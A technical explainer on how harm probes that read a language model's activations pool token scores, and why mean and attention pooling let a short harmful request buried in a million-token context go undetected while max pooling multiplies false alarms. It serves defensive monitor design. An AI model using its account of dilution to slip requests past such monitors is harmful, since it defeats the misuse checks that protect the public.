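# Pooling Token-Level Harm Probe Scores over Long Contexts

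## What a harm probe scores and what changes when the input is long

A harm probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations and estimates whether the text the model is processing is an attempt at misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI companies use probes as a first check on traffic because running them takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind the probes now used to look for cyber misuse of Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens conversations with Claude for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

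A probe scores every small piece of the text, but the company needs one decision about the whole. The pooling rule is the function that combines the scores into one. A rule that works on a prompt of a few hundred words can fail on a prompt as long as several novels.

### Tokens, activations and the probe

Language models process text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* notes that long words are split into several. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Google Cloud's *Long context* equates one million tokens to about 50,000 lines of code or eight average-length novels.

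The model passes these tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, whose length varies by model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. Activations often encode properties of the text simply enough for a small classifier to detect, although a person can't interpret the numbers by looking at them.

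A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The result sⱼ is the token score, and a higher score indicates greater harm. The sigmoid function converts scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, +4 becomes 0.98, and −2 becomes 0.12. The conversion preserves their order, so the raw scores are enough for most purposes, and they are easier to add and average.

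Most of the computation behind a probe's score goes into producing the activations, which the model has to do anyway to answer. The model ordinarily uses these activations once and discards them, so Anthropic describes the information a probe gets as coming "almost for free". McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their most elaborate probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate eight-billion-parameter model doing the same monitoring needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

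Reading every layer takes more compute, but still much less than running a separate classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that an all-layer probe on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their estimate assumes smaller dimensions than McKenzie and colleagues list for the same model. With the larger dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token, which is still far below 8 billion.

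Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the model by about 25%. For a probe, they assume an illustrative 0.1%, because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model. The saving also depends on the model already processing exactly the text the probe needs. When they tried appending a short question about harm to each input and probing the last token, the model had to process extra text, and the assumed overhead rose to 3%.

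### Four steps from activations to a verdict

Probe designs differ a good deal in their details, but Kramár and colleagues fit the ones they compare into a common scheme. Counting the final decision, it has four steps:

1. Transform each activation. A plain linear probe skips this and uses the activation as it is. Google's more elaborate probes first pass it through a small neural network with two layers of width 100.
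2. Score each transformed activation with a weighted sum like the one above. Some designs have several sets of weights, called heads, and so produce several scores per token.
3. Pool the token scores into one score for the input.
4. Compare the pooled score with a threshold, and flag the input if the score is higher.

The transforming and scoring steps handle one token at a time and work the same way at position 12 as at position 900,000. Pooling is the only step that combines tokens, so only its arithmetic depends on how many there are. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats pooling as a separate design decision because the underlying classifier takes a single vector, so a whole text has to be reduced to one. In several of their experiments, Kramár and colleagues train a probe with one pooling rule and run it with another.

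Some papers average the activations and then score the average. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the token scores, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. If the pooling rule takes the highest score instead, the tokens have to be scored first.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the system flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces the FNR but raises the FPR. How much the FPR rises for a given drop in the FNR depends on how much the scores of harmful and benign inputs overlap.

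In an extreme case from *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the threshold for a probe on a Llama model was the fifth percentile of scores for a set of harmful requests, so about 95% of that set scored above it. The same threshold blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in a different test set, which paired harmful requests with harmless ones about the same material. That is an FPR of nearly 99%, even though the probe separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well.

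A low FPR matters because almost all real traffic is benign. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of it. At an FPR of 1%, a million benign requests produce 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore tend to fix the FPR at some small value and measure how much harm the probe still catches. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for "high-stakes" conversations, a broader category than misuse that includes, for example, requests for medical advice. Their best probe caught 43% of these conversations at an FPR of 1%, which is an FNR of 57%. They conclude that such a probe should not act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though it can still select conversations for a more compute-intensive classifier to examine.

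### What a token score reflects

A language model computes each token's activation from that token and the text before it, so a probe's score at a token depends on more than that one word. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues accordingly define their probe's output at a token as the probability that the exchange is harmful given everything up to that point. For example, the last word of "how do I make it" has a different activation after a paragraph about sourdough than after a paragraph about nerve agents.

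The models discussed here process text from left to right, so a token's activations can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. If someone pastes in a large codebase and puts a harmful request at the end, the activations for the code contain no trace of the request. They can contain some trace of it if the request comes first, but how much has to be measured.

Individual words can still strongly affect a probe's classification. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a question from someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in the CBRN domain, where legitimate experts share much of their vocabulary with attackers. Sensitive terms in harmless conversations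 raise a few token scores and cause false alarms.

The score for the whole input depends on the pooling rule. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" has a high token score, but their probe takes a weighted average that gives the most weight to "research" and "purposes", so it rates the input as low-stakes. A rule that took the highest token score would have used only the score for "jammer".

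### One label for the whole input

Each training input for these probes has a single label, harmful or benign, which doesn't identify which tokens are harmful. Training adjusts the weights to match the pooled scores to the labels as closely as possible. A harmful example might contain two sentences about malware and three paragraphs of pleasantries, and the label applies equally to all of it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues show why it is awkward to train a probe by applying each conversation's label to every token in it. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless passage, and then only one turns harmful. The shared opening would be labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other. Its activations are identical in both, so the best the probe can do is predict a probability of 0.5 throughout the harmless passage.

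Pooling the token scores before comparing them with the label avoids that problem, because only the pooled score has to match the label. But the pooling rule then determines which tokens' scores change during training, so a different rule would have produced different token scores from the same data.

### Short training inputs, long real ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts (all under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They left out long prompts because training on them takes far more resources. But Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. To imitate such long inputs, the team surrounded ordinary coding requests from users with whole software repositories until the prompts were close to the maximum length.

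Other groups' data is shorter still than Google's attack prompts, or not much longer:

| Data | Length in tokens |
|---|---|
| General high-stakes examples, He and colleagues | about 300 on average |
| CBRN exchanges, He and colleagues | about 3,000 on average |
| All datasets, McKenzie and colleagues | at most 4,000 |
| Short attack prompts, Kramár and colleagues | under 10,000 |
| Jailbreak test set, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | cut off at 20,000 |
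| Long benign prompts, Kramár and colleagues | over 900,000 on average, at most 1,040,000 |

The longest prompts in the table are more than 100 times as long as any short attack in Google's data and nearly 350 times as long as an average CBRN exchange. Good results on the shorter datasets are therefore weak evidence of how a probe will behave on the longest inputs.

As the text around a harmful request grows, the request becomes a smaller share of the input, so averaging over all tokens dilutes its scores. The input also contains more benign tokens, any of which could get a misleadingly high score.

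The activations may also change with length. *LongGuard* (2026) studies safety classifiers on long inputs and distinguishes the effect of a shrinking share of harmful tokens from instability caused by length itself. Its benchmark embeds a short labelled sample in neutral text and varies the total length, the sample's position and the kind of filler. It uses paired test sets to tell the two effects apart.

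*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives some evidence for the second effect. Ronchetti studied kNNGuard, a detector that compares the activation of an input's last token with stored activations from 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, where random guessing gives 0.5. With stored examples of at most 256 tokens, the activation part of the detector scored 0.742 on short inputs and 0.554 on inputs above 1,000 tokens. Using longer stored examples for the longer inputs raised the second figure to 0.722, even though the detector still read only the last token.

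A mismatch between short and long activations is the likelier explanation for that recovery. Buried harm cannot explain much of it, because the harmful topic ran through this dataset's long prompts from beginning to end, leaving little benign text to bury it in. kNNGuard is not a linear probe, so the size of the loss may be different for one. Still, it would be rash to assume that a probe's token scores have the same average and spread at 500,000 tokens as at 500.

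### A worked example

An idealised case without that drift isolates the effect of pooling. A harmful span of 50 tokens, about 37 English words, has token scores that average +4, and the benign text around it has scores that average −2. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each token's score is independent of its neighbours'. If the input is 1,000 tokens long in total, the harmful span makes up 5% of it. That share falls to 0.05% at 100,000 tokens and 0.005% at 1,000,000.

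A probe with these numbers is very good at separating harmful tokens from benign ones, since the two average scores are six standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them, at +1, would misclassify about 1 in 740 harmful tokens and the same share of benign ones. The scores are equally good at all three lengths, so if a pooling rule does well at 1,000 tokens and badly at 1,000,000, the cause is the rule or a threshold chosen for the shorter input.

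In real text, neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the errors in their scores tend to go in the same direction, and averaging a few of them removes less noise than averaging independent scores would. Benign text such as a security manual or a chemistry paper can also include long stretches that score well above −2, and a million-token input can contain many of them.

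## Averaging over all tokens and how it dilutes a short harmful span

Mean pooling adds up the token scores and divides by the number of tokens, so every token counts equally. Attention pooling also averages the scores, but gives some tokens more weight than others. This weighting works well to keep a short harmful span from being diluted in a context of a few thousand tokens, but much less well in a context of a million.

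### The mean-pooled score

Take an input of n tokens that contains a harmful span of k tokens. If the span's scores average H and the remaining n − k scores average B, the mean-pooled score is

(k·H + (n − k)·B) / n = B + (H − B)·k/n

The mean score over all tokens equals B, the average score of the benign tokens, plus the gap between the harmful span's average and B multiplied by the span's share of the input. If the span's length stays fixed, each doubling of the input's length halves the amount the span adds to the score.

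In the worked example, H is +4, B is −2 and k is 50, so the pooled score is −2 + 300/n. The harmful span scores +4 on its own. Adding 100 tokens of benign text, about 75 words, lowers the score to zero, and adding more makes it negative. The score is −1.7 at 1,000 total tokens and −1.9997 at 1,000,000, compared with −2 for an input with no harmful text.

A harmful input with a negative average score can still be detected, because the threshold doesn't have to be zero. If every input were 1,000 tokens long, a developer could set the threshold at −1.85, halfway between the harmful and benign averages. This would work almost perfectly under the example's assumptions, because the harmful span raises the average by 0.3, while the average of 1,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

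As the input length n grows, the rise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If the developer sets a separate threshold for each length to keep the FPR at 1%, mean pooling catches nearly every harmful input at 1,000 tokens, about 75% at 10,000, 8% at 100,000 and 2% at 1,000,000. Flagging inputs at random with the same FPR would catch 1%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on all benign texts having the same average score. A tutorial on penetration testing probably has a higher average than a recipe. If the averages of benign texts vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the share of harmful inputs caught at 1,000 tokens drops from nearly all to about 9%. Averaging over more tokens of the same tutorial doesn't help, because its true average is higher.

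The formula also shows that length dilutes a span only if the added text scores lower than the span. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, make a related argument about text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to represent whole passages. They take k sentence vectors of length 1 and average them. If D is the mean cosine distance between pairs of sentences, the mean distance between a sentence and the pooled vector is exactly

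1 − √(1 − D·(k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences, a D of 0.2 gives a distance of 0.09 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.26. Gao and colleagues conclude that varied content does more than length to make a pooled vector unrepresentative. When they checked the relationship on groups of ten sentences, they found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two distances.

Their measure averages over all the sentences, which hides the case that matters for misuse, a short harmful span in a long text. For 99 identical sentences and one unrelated sentence, the formula gives a mean distance of only 0.01, so the pooled vector looks faithful to the text even though the unrelated sentence is at a distance of 0.99 from it.

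### Weighting the tokens

Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. The probe has two learned vectors. One of them, v, produces the token score sⱼ = v · xⱼ, much as in a linear probe. The other, q, produces a query score aⱼ = q · xⱼ, which determines the token's weight. A function called softmax turns the query scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(aⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(aᵢ)

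pooled score = Σⱼ (weight of token j) · sⱼ

McKenzie and colleagues use one such pair of vectors. Kramár and colleagues use several heads, each with its own pair, and add up the results. They also point out that updating the softmax for each generated token takes little computation, because it requires only two running totals per head, one for the weighted scores and one for the weights.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried softmax-weighted pooling, which has no separate query vector. It weights each token in proportion to e^(sⱼ/T), where sⱼ is the token's score and T is a constant called the temperature. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, as in mean pooling, and a temperature close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. They used a temperature of 5.

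A drawback of using one vector to both score and weight tokens is that softmax-weighted pooling always gives the most weight to the highest-scoring token. The attention probe could give "jammer" less weight than other words despite its high token score.

To see how attention pooling behaves as the input grows, suppose the query scores of the harmful tokens exceed all the others by d. Each harmful token then counts as much as e^d benign ones, and the span's share of the total weight is

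k·e^d / (k·e^d + n − k)

With d = 0 this is k/n, the same as mean pooling. With d = 6, each harmful token counts as much as 403 benign ones, so the 50-token span counts as much as about 20,000. The pooled score in the worked example is −2 plus six times the span's share:

| Input length in tokens | Mean-pooled score | Span's share of attention weight, d = 6 | Attention-pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
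| 1,000 | −1.70 | 95.5% | +3.73 |
| 10,000 | −1.97 | 67.0% | +2.02 |
| 100,000 | −1.997 | 16.8% | −0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.9997 | 2.0% | −1.88 |

The attention-pooled score reaches zero when the span's share falls to a third, which happens at about 40,400 tokens, compared with 150 for mean pooling. The span still loses its influence eventually, and at a million tokens the two rules give similar scores. On the near-million-token prompts that Kramár and colleagues built, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks and an attention probe missed 88%.

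With a larger d, the problem would appear only in longer contexts. Each unit added to d multiplies the length at which it appears by about 2.7. At a million tokens, keeping the pooled score above zero requires a d of about 9.2, and keeping 95% of the weight on the span requires about 12.8.

Assuming that every benign token has the same low query score favors the probe. A large code repository may well contain passages about passwords or network traffic whose query scores are as high as the span's. If 1% of the benign tokens in a million-token input score that high, the span's share falls from 2% to 0.4%.

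Softmax-weighted pooling would miss the span at a shorter context length. At a temperature of 5, the six-point difference between the harmful and benign token scores acts like a d of only 1.2, and the pooled score reaches zero at about 380 tokens if we ignore the variation within each group. This isn't an estimate for the probe McKenzie and colleagues trained, because the effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the scores, and training can make the scores larger.

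### Why softmax weights shrink

The pattern in the table follows from a lemma in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2025). If all n query scores lie between fixed numbers m and M, and the softmax divides them by a fixed temperature T, then each token's weight is between e^(−(M−m)/T)/n and e^((M−m)/T)/n.

The upper bound holds because the numerator of a weight is at most e^(M/T) and each of the n terms in its denominator is at least e^(m/T). Swapping m and M gives the lower bound.

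Every token's weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, even the most important token's. A span of k tokens can hold at most k times the upper bound for one token. In the worked example at a million tokens, this limit is 2.02%, and the span's actual share is 1.98%.

The lemma requires the query scores to stay within fixed limits however long the input gets. Veličković and colleagues prove that they do in a transformer whose tokens come from a finite vocabulary. Such a vocabulary gives finitely many starting vectors, and the model's layers keep the results bounded because they consist of continuous functions and weighted averages. The same reasoning applies to an attention probe, whose query vector is fixed after training.

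A small model with a single attention head, trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16, was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16. Its accuracy fell to 53.8% at 1,024 items and 12.4% at 16,384, and plots showed its attention weights spreading out as the sets grew.

Attention pooling need not fail at a million tokens, because the 1/n decline starts from a level that depends exponentially on the spread M − m. When Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through two of Google's Gemma models, the average spread across attention heads was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, but the widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7. In the worked example, a d of 14.8 would leave 99% of the weight on the harmful span even at a million tokens. These figures come from attention heads inside language models, not from probes, so they give only a rough idea of what is possible.

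Training on short inputs does little to make a probe learn such a wide gap. In a 300-token input, a d of 6 already puts 98.8% of the weight on the span, so a larger d would hardly change the pooled score or the training error. Veličković and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the modest spreads they found in Gemma. On long training inputs, a wider gap does lower the training error, and Kramár and colleagues got an attention probe to work on long prompts by training it on them.

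The evidence closest to a direct measurement at this scale comes from document search. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the relevant document in a collection placed in its context. At one key layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, or about a million tokens. The size of the output fell by only 36%, because material from irrelevant documents replaced material from the relevant one. A pooled harm score likewise drifts toward the benign average, so a diluted attack gets a confident "benign" verdict rather than an uncertain one.

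Gollapudi and colleagues also found that the relevant document's own attention scores got worse as the collection grew, an effect that the formula with a constant d leaves out. If the same happens in a harm probe, the span's share will fall faster than the table shows.

### Sharpening the weights for longer inputs

Lowering the temperature concentrates the weights. At zero, the highest-scoring token gets all the weight and the lemma no longer applies. Veličković and colleagues advise against setting the temperature to zero in a model that has already been trained, because on large inputs the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

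Their alternative, adaptive temperature, computes the softmax once and measures the entropy of the weights, which is high when the weight is spread over many tokens and low when most of it is concentrated on a few. It then uses a fitted curve to convert the entropy into a temperature of at most 1 and recomputes the softmax at that temperature.

The method raised accuracy at finding the largest item only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. For Gemma 2B, applying the method only at inference didn't work well, but fine-tuning the model with it improved results on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. The paper calls the method ad hoc and stresses that the theory still applies to it, because any temperature that stays above some fixed positive value still gives weights that shrink as 1/n.

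Their curve would also need refitting for long-context probes. When the weights are spread almost evenly over a million tokens, the entropy is close to 13.8, and the published formula gives a negative temperature, which makes no sense.

Another approach ties the sharpening to the input's length, n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every query score by s·log n, where s is a learned constant and log is the natural logarithm. Nakanishi chose a logarithm because, when a small language model learned a separate multiplier for every input length up to 1,024 tokens, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

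With this change, e^d in the formula for the span's share becomes n^(s·d):

k·n^(s·d) / (k·n^(s·d) + n − k)

Both the span's weight and the total weight of the other tokens now grow as powers of n. If d is greater than 1/s, the span's share approaches 100% as the input grows. If d is smaller, the share still falls toward zero, but more slowly than before.

In the worked example, suppose s is set so that the rescaling changes nothing at 1,000 tokens. At a million tokens log n is twice as large, so the gap of 6 acts like a gap of 12. The span then holds 89% of the weight, compared with 2% without rescaling, and the pooled score is +3.3 instead of −1.9. Because d is slightly below 1/s, the span's share still eventually vanishes, but only at far greater lengths.

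Tests on language models are encouraging but less dramatic. Nakanishi trained models on inputs of 1,024 tokens, and those with the rescaled softmax could fairly reliably retrieve a key piece of information from inputs about ten times as long. In the search model of Gollapudi and colleagues, rescaling raised top-answer accuracy from 0.2% to roughly 17% on one dataset with 10,000 documents, compared with 20.2% for a conventional search model. The relevant document's share of the attention weight at the key layer rose about tenfold, but only to 0.019, and Gollapudi and colleagues describe the fix as partial.

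It isn't settled whether log n is the right factor. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, cites an analysis by Chen and colleagues that found log n scaling necessary to keep attention sharp. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, note that existing work supports factors from the square root of log n to (log n)². They prove that the right factor depends on how many competing scores lie close to the highest. A factor that is too small leaves the top scores mixed together, while one that is too large puts nearly all the weight on very few tokens. If this also holds for probes, the best factor could differ between a code repository and a novel.

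Rescaling also magnifies differences among benign tokens. A benign token whose query score is 3 above that of its neighbours gets as much weight as 20 of them at 1,000 tokens, and with rescaling as much as 403 of them at a million. The pooled score therefore depends on fewer tokens as the context grows, so the rule behaves more like a maximum and becomes more sensitive to stray high scores.

A related family of functions, called entmax, gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a token to a softmax always takes some weight from every other token, while adding a token with a low enough score to entmax takes none. One member of the family ignores every token that scores more than 1 below the top, so in the worked example it would leave all the weight on the harmful span at any length.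 In that paper, a version that also adjusts to length reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task at about 65,000 tokens after training on inputs of 64 tokens.

There appears to be no published test of adaptive temperature or log n rescaling on a harm probe. McKenzie and colleagues keep their temperature at 5 for all lengths. Kramár and colleagues encountered dilution, but the remedies they describe are maxima, short windows and training on long inputs. He and colleagues compare their method with five earlier pooling rules, none of which adjusts a softmax to input length. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had proposed an exponential moving average for long inputs, which changes how token scores are averaged without using a softmax.

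The experiment would be easy to run, since a probe is small and only its weighting formula would change. Results from language models are a weak guide to its outcome, because those models have many attention layers and can learn to work with a modified softmax. A probe pools only once, and its output is the final harm score.

### When an average is the better rule

Mean pooling works well when the evidence is spread through the whole text. Suppose the token scores in a harmful text of 100 tokens average −1, compared with −2 in a benign text, again with independent errors and a standard deviation of 1. A single token's expected score is then only one standard deviation higher in the harmful text. But the average of all 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its expected value is ten standard deviations higher. At an FPR of 1%, mean pooling would catch almost every such text, while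 taking the highest token score would catch about 28%.

Averaging also limits the effect of a single wrong score. If the probe gives one benign token in a 1,000-token input a badly wrong score of +10, the mean-pooled score rises by only 0.012.

McKenzie and colleagues found this kind of advantage in practice. They trained six types of probe on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written these in pairs, one describing a high-stakes situation and the other a low-stakes one, and the team removed examples whose label was ambiguous. They then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, each with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts:

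| Test set | Contents | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts that try to elicit harmful output | 23 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant | 276 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 328 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations involving software tools | 804 |

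The attention, softmax-weighted and mean probes did best overall, with small differences between them. The attention probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across the six sets, and the softmax-weighted probe scored slightly higher. Using the maximum token score or the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens did worse. A probe that read only the last token was consistently poor. The mean probe was the strongest of the averaging rules when training data was scarce.

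McKenzie and colleagues think the averaging rules won because the label often depends on the whole conversation, and only those rules take every token into account. This is plausible because GPT-4o assigned the labels by judging the whole situation each text described. The explanation also fits the exception, MTS Dialog, where the maximum and the 40-token windows came close to the averages. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may settle the label there. But they didn't test the explanation directly, for instance by varying how concentrated the evidence was.

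Detecting a high-stakes situation also differs from detecting an attack, because one sentence can make a prompt an attack, whatever surrounds it. The ranking is therefore good evidence about short texts in which the property is spread throughout, but we can infer little from it about a request buried in a code repository. The training examples averaged 99 tokens, and the longest test set averaged 804. At 804 tokens, attention pooling with a d of 6 would still put 96% of its weight on a 50-token span, so these tests could hardly have revealed the dilution that appears at a million tokens.

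He and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on smaller models, using the same six high-stakes test sets and a set of CBRN conversations. The pooling rules performed about equally well on the high-stakes texts. Their own rule, which averages the scores of several short windows, trailed the best one by at most 1.4 percentage points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On the CBRN conversations, which were about ten times as long, their rule outperformed the mean, softmax-weighted and attention probes. They attributed the difference to the high-stakes texts being shorter and the definition of "high-stakes" being looser. Length, topic and labelling all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

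Kramár and colleagues also found attention probes highly effective on public datasets whose training and test inputs came from the same distribution. They suggest attention pooling may be the best choice when a deployed probe will see inputs similar to its training data.

McKenzie and colleagues noticed that their attention probe could give a high-stakes request a lower score when it appeared in a low-stakes context, even in a short prompt. Their 18-word example asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. Softmax weighting with a d of 6 can't explain the lower score, because the harmful half of such a prompt would hold more than 99% of the weight. Either the probe's query scores differed by much less than 6, or the harmless opening changed the activations of the words that followed.

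## Taking the highest token score and the false alarms that grow with length

Max pooling gives the whole input the score of its highest-scoring token, so a short harmful span counts as much in a million-token input as in a hundred-token one. But a single benign token with a high enough score causes a false alarm, and a longer input contains more tokens that could cause one.

### Why added text can't dilute a maximum

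Adding text to an input adds more token scores, but these can't lower the highest one, so the pooled score is always at least as high as the highest score in the harmful span. In the worked example, the highest of the span's 50 scores averages about +6.2, whether the input has 1,000 tokens or 1,000,000.

This reasoning assumes that the original tokens keep their scores. They do if the new text comes after the span. But text placed before the span can change its activations and lower its scores, as may have happened in the Barcelona example, and taking the maximum does not prevent this.

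Malware detectors face a similar problem when attackers pad a malicious program with harmless features. *More Is Never Less* (2026) compares detectors that add up a program's features with detectors that take a maximum in each of several channels. Harmless features could cancel malicious evidence in a sum, but they couldn't lower a maximum. But some channels counted as evidence that a program was benign, and attackers could raise those. Padding is therefore guaranteed not to lower the harm score only if every maximum counts toward harm.

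### How the false positive rate grows

Let p be the probability that a single benign token scores above the threshold. If the scores are independent, all n tokens of a benign input stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule flags the input in every other case:

FPR(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

While n·p is small, the FPR is close to n·p, so doubling the length roughly doubles the false alarms.

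A threshold of 3 in the worked example is five standard deviations above the benign average, which makes p about 1 in 3.5 million. Because 84% of harmful tokens score above 3, the chance that all 50 fall short is negligible. The false alarms depend on the length:

| Input length in tokens | FPR at a threshold of 3 | Average highest benign score | Threshold for an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03% | +1.24 | 2.26 |
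| 10,000 | 0.3% | +1.85 | 2.75 |
| 100,000 | 3% | +2.38 | 3.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | +2.86 | 3.61 |

A developer who tested only on 1,000-token inputs might well choose the threshold of 2.26, since it gives an FPR of 1% at that length. A million-token input has a thousand times as many chances to exceed the threshold, so the FPR would rise to 10% at 10,000 tokens, 63% at 100,000 and over 99.99% at 1,000,000.

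### How high the highest benign score gets

The highest of n normally distributed scores, measured from their average, grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n), where σ is their standard deviation. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives this as an upper bound on the expected maximum, even when the scores are correlated.

The proof is short. Take σ = 1 and an average of zero, and let t be any positive number. The quantity e^(t·max) is one of the n terms e^(t·Xⱼ), so it can't exceed their sum, and each of those terms has an expected value of e^(t²/2). Since the exponential function curves upward, e^(t·E[max]) is at most the expected value of e^(t·max). Together these give

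e^(t·E[max]) ≤ n·e^(t²/2), and so E[max] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

The formula overestimates the average maximum at realistic lengths. In a simulation in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, the highest of 4,096 values averaged about 3.63, compared with 4.08 from the formula. The ratio of the true average to the formula's value approaches 1 slowly, and at a million values the formula still gives 5.26 when the true average is about 4.86.

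The threshold that keeps max pooling's FPR at 1% rises by only 1.35 when the input becomes a thousand times longer. In the worked example, at a million tokens and a threshold of 3.61, max pooling still catches nearly every harmful input, while mean pooling catches 2% at the same FPR.

The result depends heavily on how rare extreme scores are. Suppose the scores keep the same averages and standard deviation but follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal one. The highest score then grows roughly in proportion to ln n instead of its square root. The threshold for an FPR of 1% rises from 5.6 at 1,000 tokens to 10.5 at 1,000,000. Max pooling catches 92% of harmful inputs at 1,000 tokens, but at 1,000,000 it catches barely more than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

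Tests on short text can't easily tell these cases apart. If token scores are independent, an FPR of 1% at a million tokens allows only one benign token in 100 million to exceed the threshold, so choosing that threshold takes a great deal of benign text.

### When neighbouring tokens err together

The errors of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so a misleading passage might put ten tokens above the threshold but flag the input only once. For a given p, the false alarm rate is therefore lower than the formula predicts.

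Statisticians measure the effect with the extremal index, θ, a number between 0 and 1. According to *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020), values above a high level come in clusters with an average size of 1/θ, and the maximum of n correlated values behaves like the maximum of θ·n independent ones. The FPR becomes approximately

1 − (1 − p)^(θ·n)

If alarms came in clusters of ten, the FPR at a million tokens and a threshold of 3 would fall from 25% to 2.8%, the same as for 100,000 independent tokens. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum* (2015), a paper on fluctuating loads, describes a simple way to estimate θ. Two values above the threshold belong to the same cluster if they are less than a chosen distance apart, and θ is 1 divided by the average cluster size. A developer could apply this directly to token scores from long benign inputs.

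When high scores cluster, there are fewer chances for a false alarm by a constant factor, but the number of chances still grows in proportion to input length. The reduction may also be small, because when scores are jointly normal and their correlation fades with distance, clusters shrink toward single tokens as the threshold rises.

Correlation also makes harmful spans harder to detect. If the errors of all 50 harmful tokens were perfectly correlated, the span would have one chance to exceed the threshold instead of 50, and max pooling would miss 16% of spans at a threshold of 3 and 35% at 3.61.

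A more serious problem for the formula is that p varies with the subject. Suppose a million-token input includes a 1,000-token security tutorial whose scores average 0 instead of −2. If errors are independent, the tutorial alone has a 74% chance of causing a false alarm at a threshold of 3, about three times the chance for the rest of the input.

### Max pooling on real text

Max pooling has had mixed results in experiments on short text. McKenzie and colleagues found that it did worse than averaging on their high-stakes conversations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for a probe that used only the last token, 0.885 for max pooling and 0.853 for the mean of all tokens. No text in that comparison was longer than 512 tokens, so max pooling can lose accuracy even when the text is too short for length to be the problem.

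Max pooling also did worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), by up to 0.10 AUROC. But those probes were trained only on last-token activations. The paper attributes the lower AUROC to applying such a probe to every token and leaves open how a probe trained on all tokens would do.

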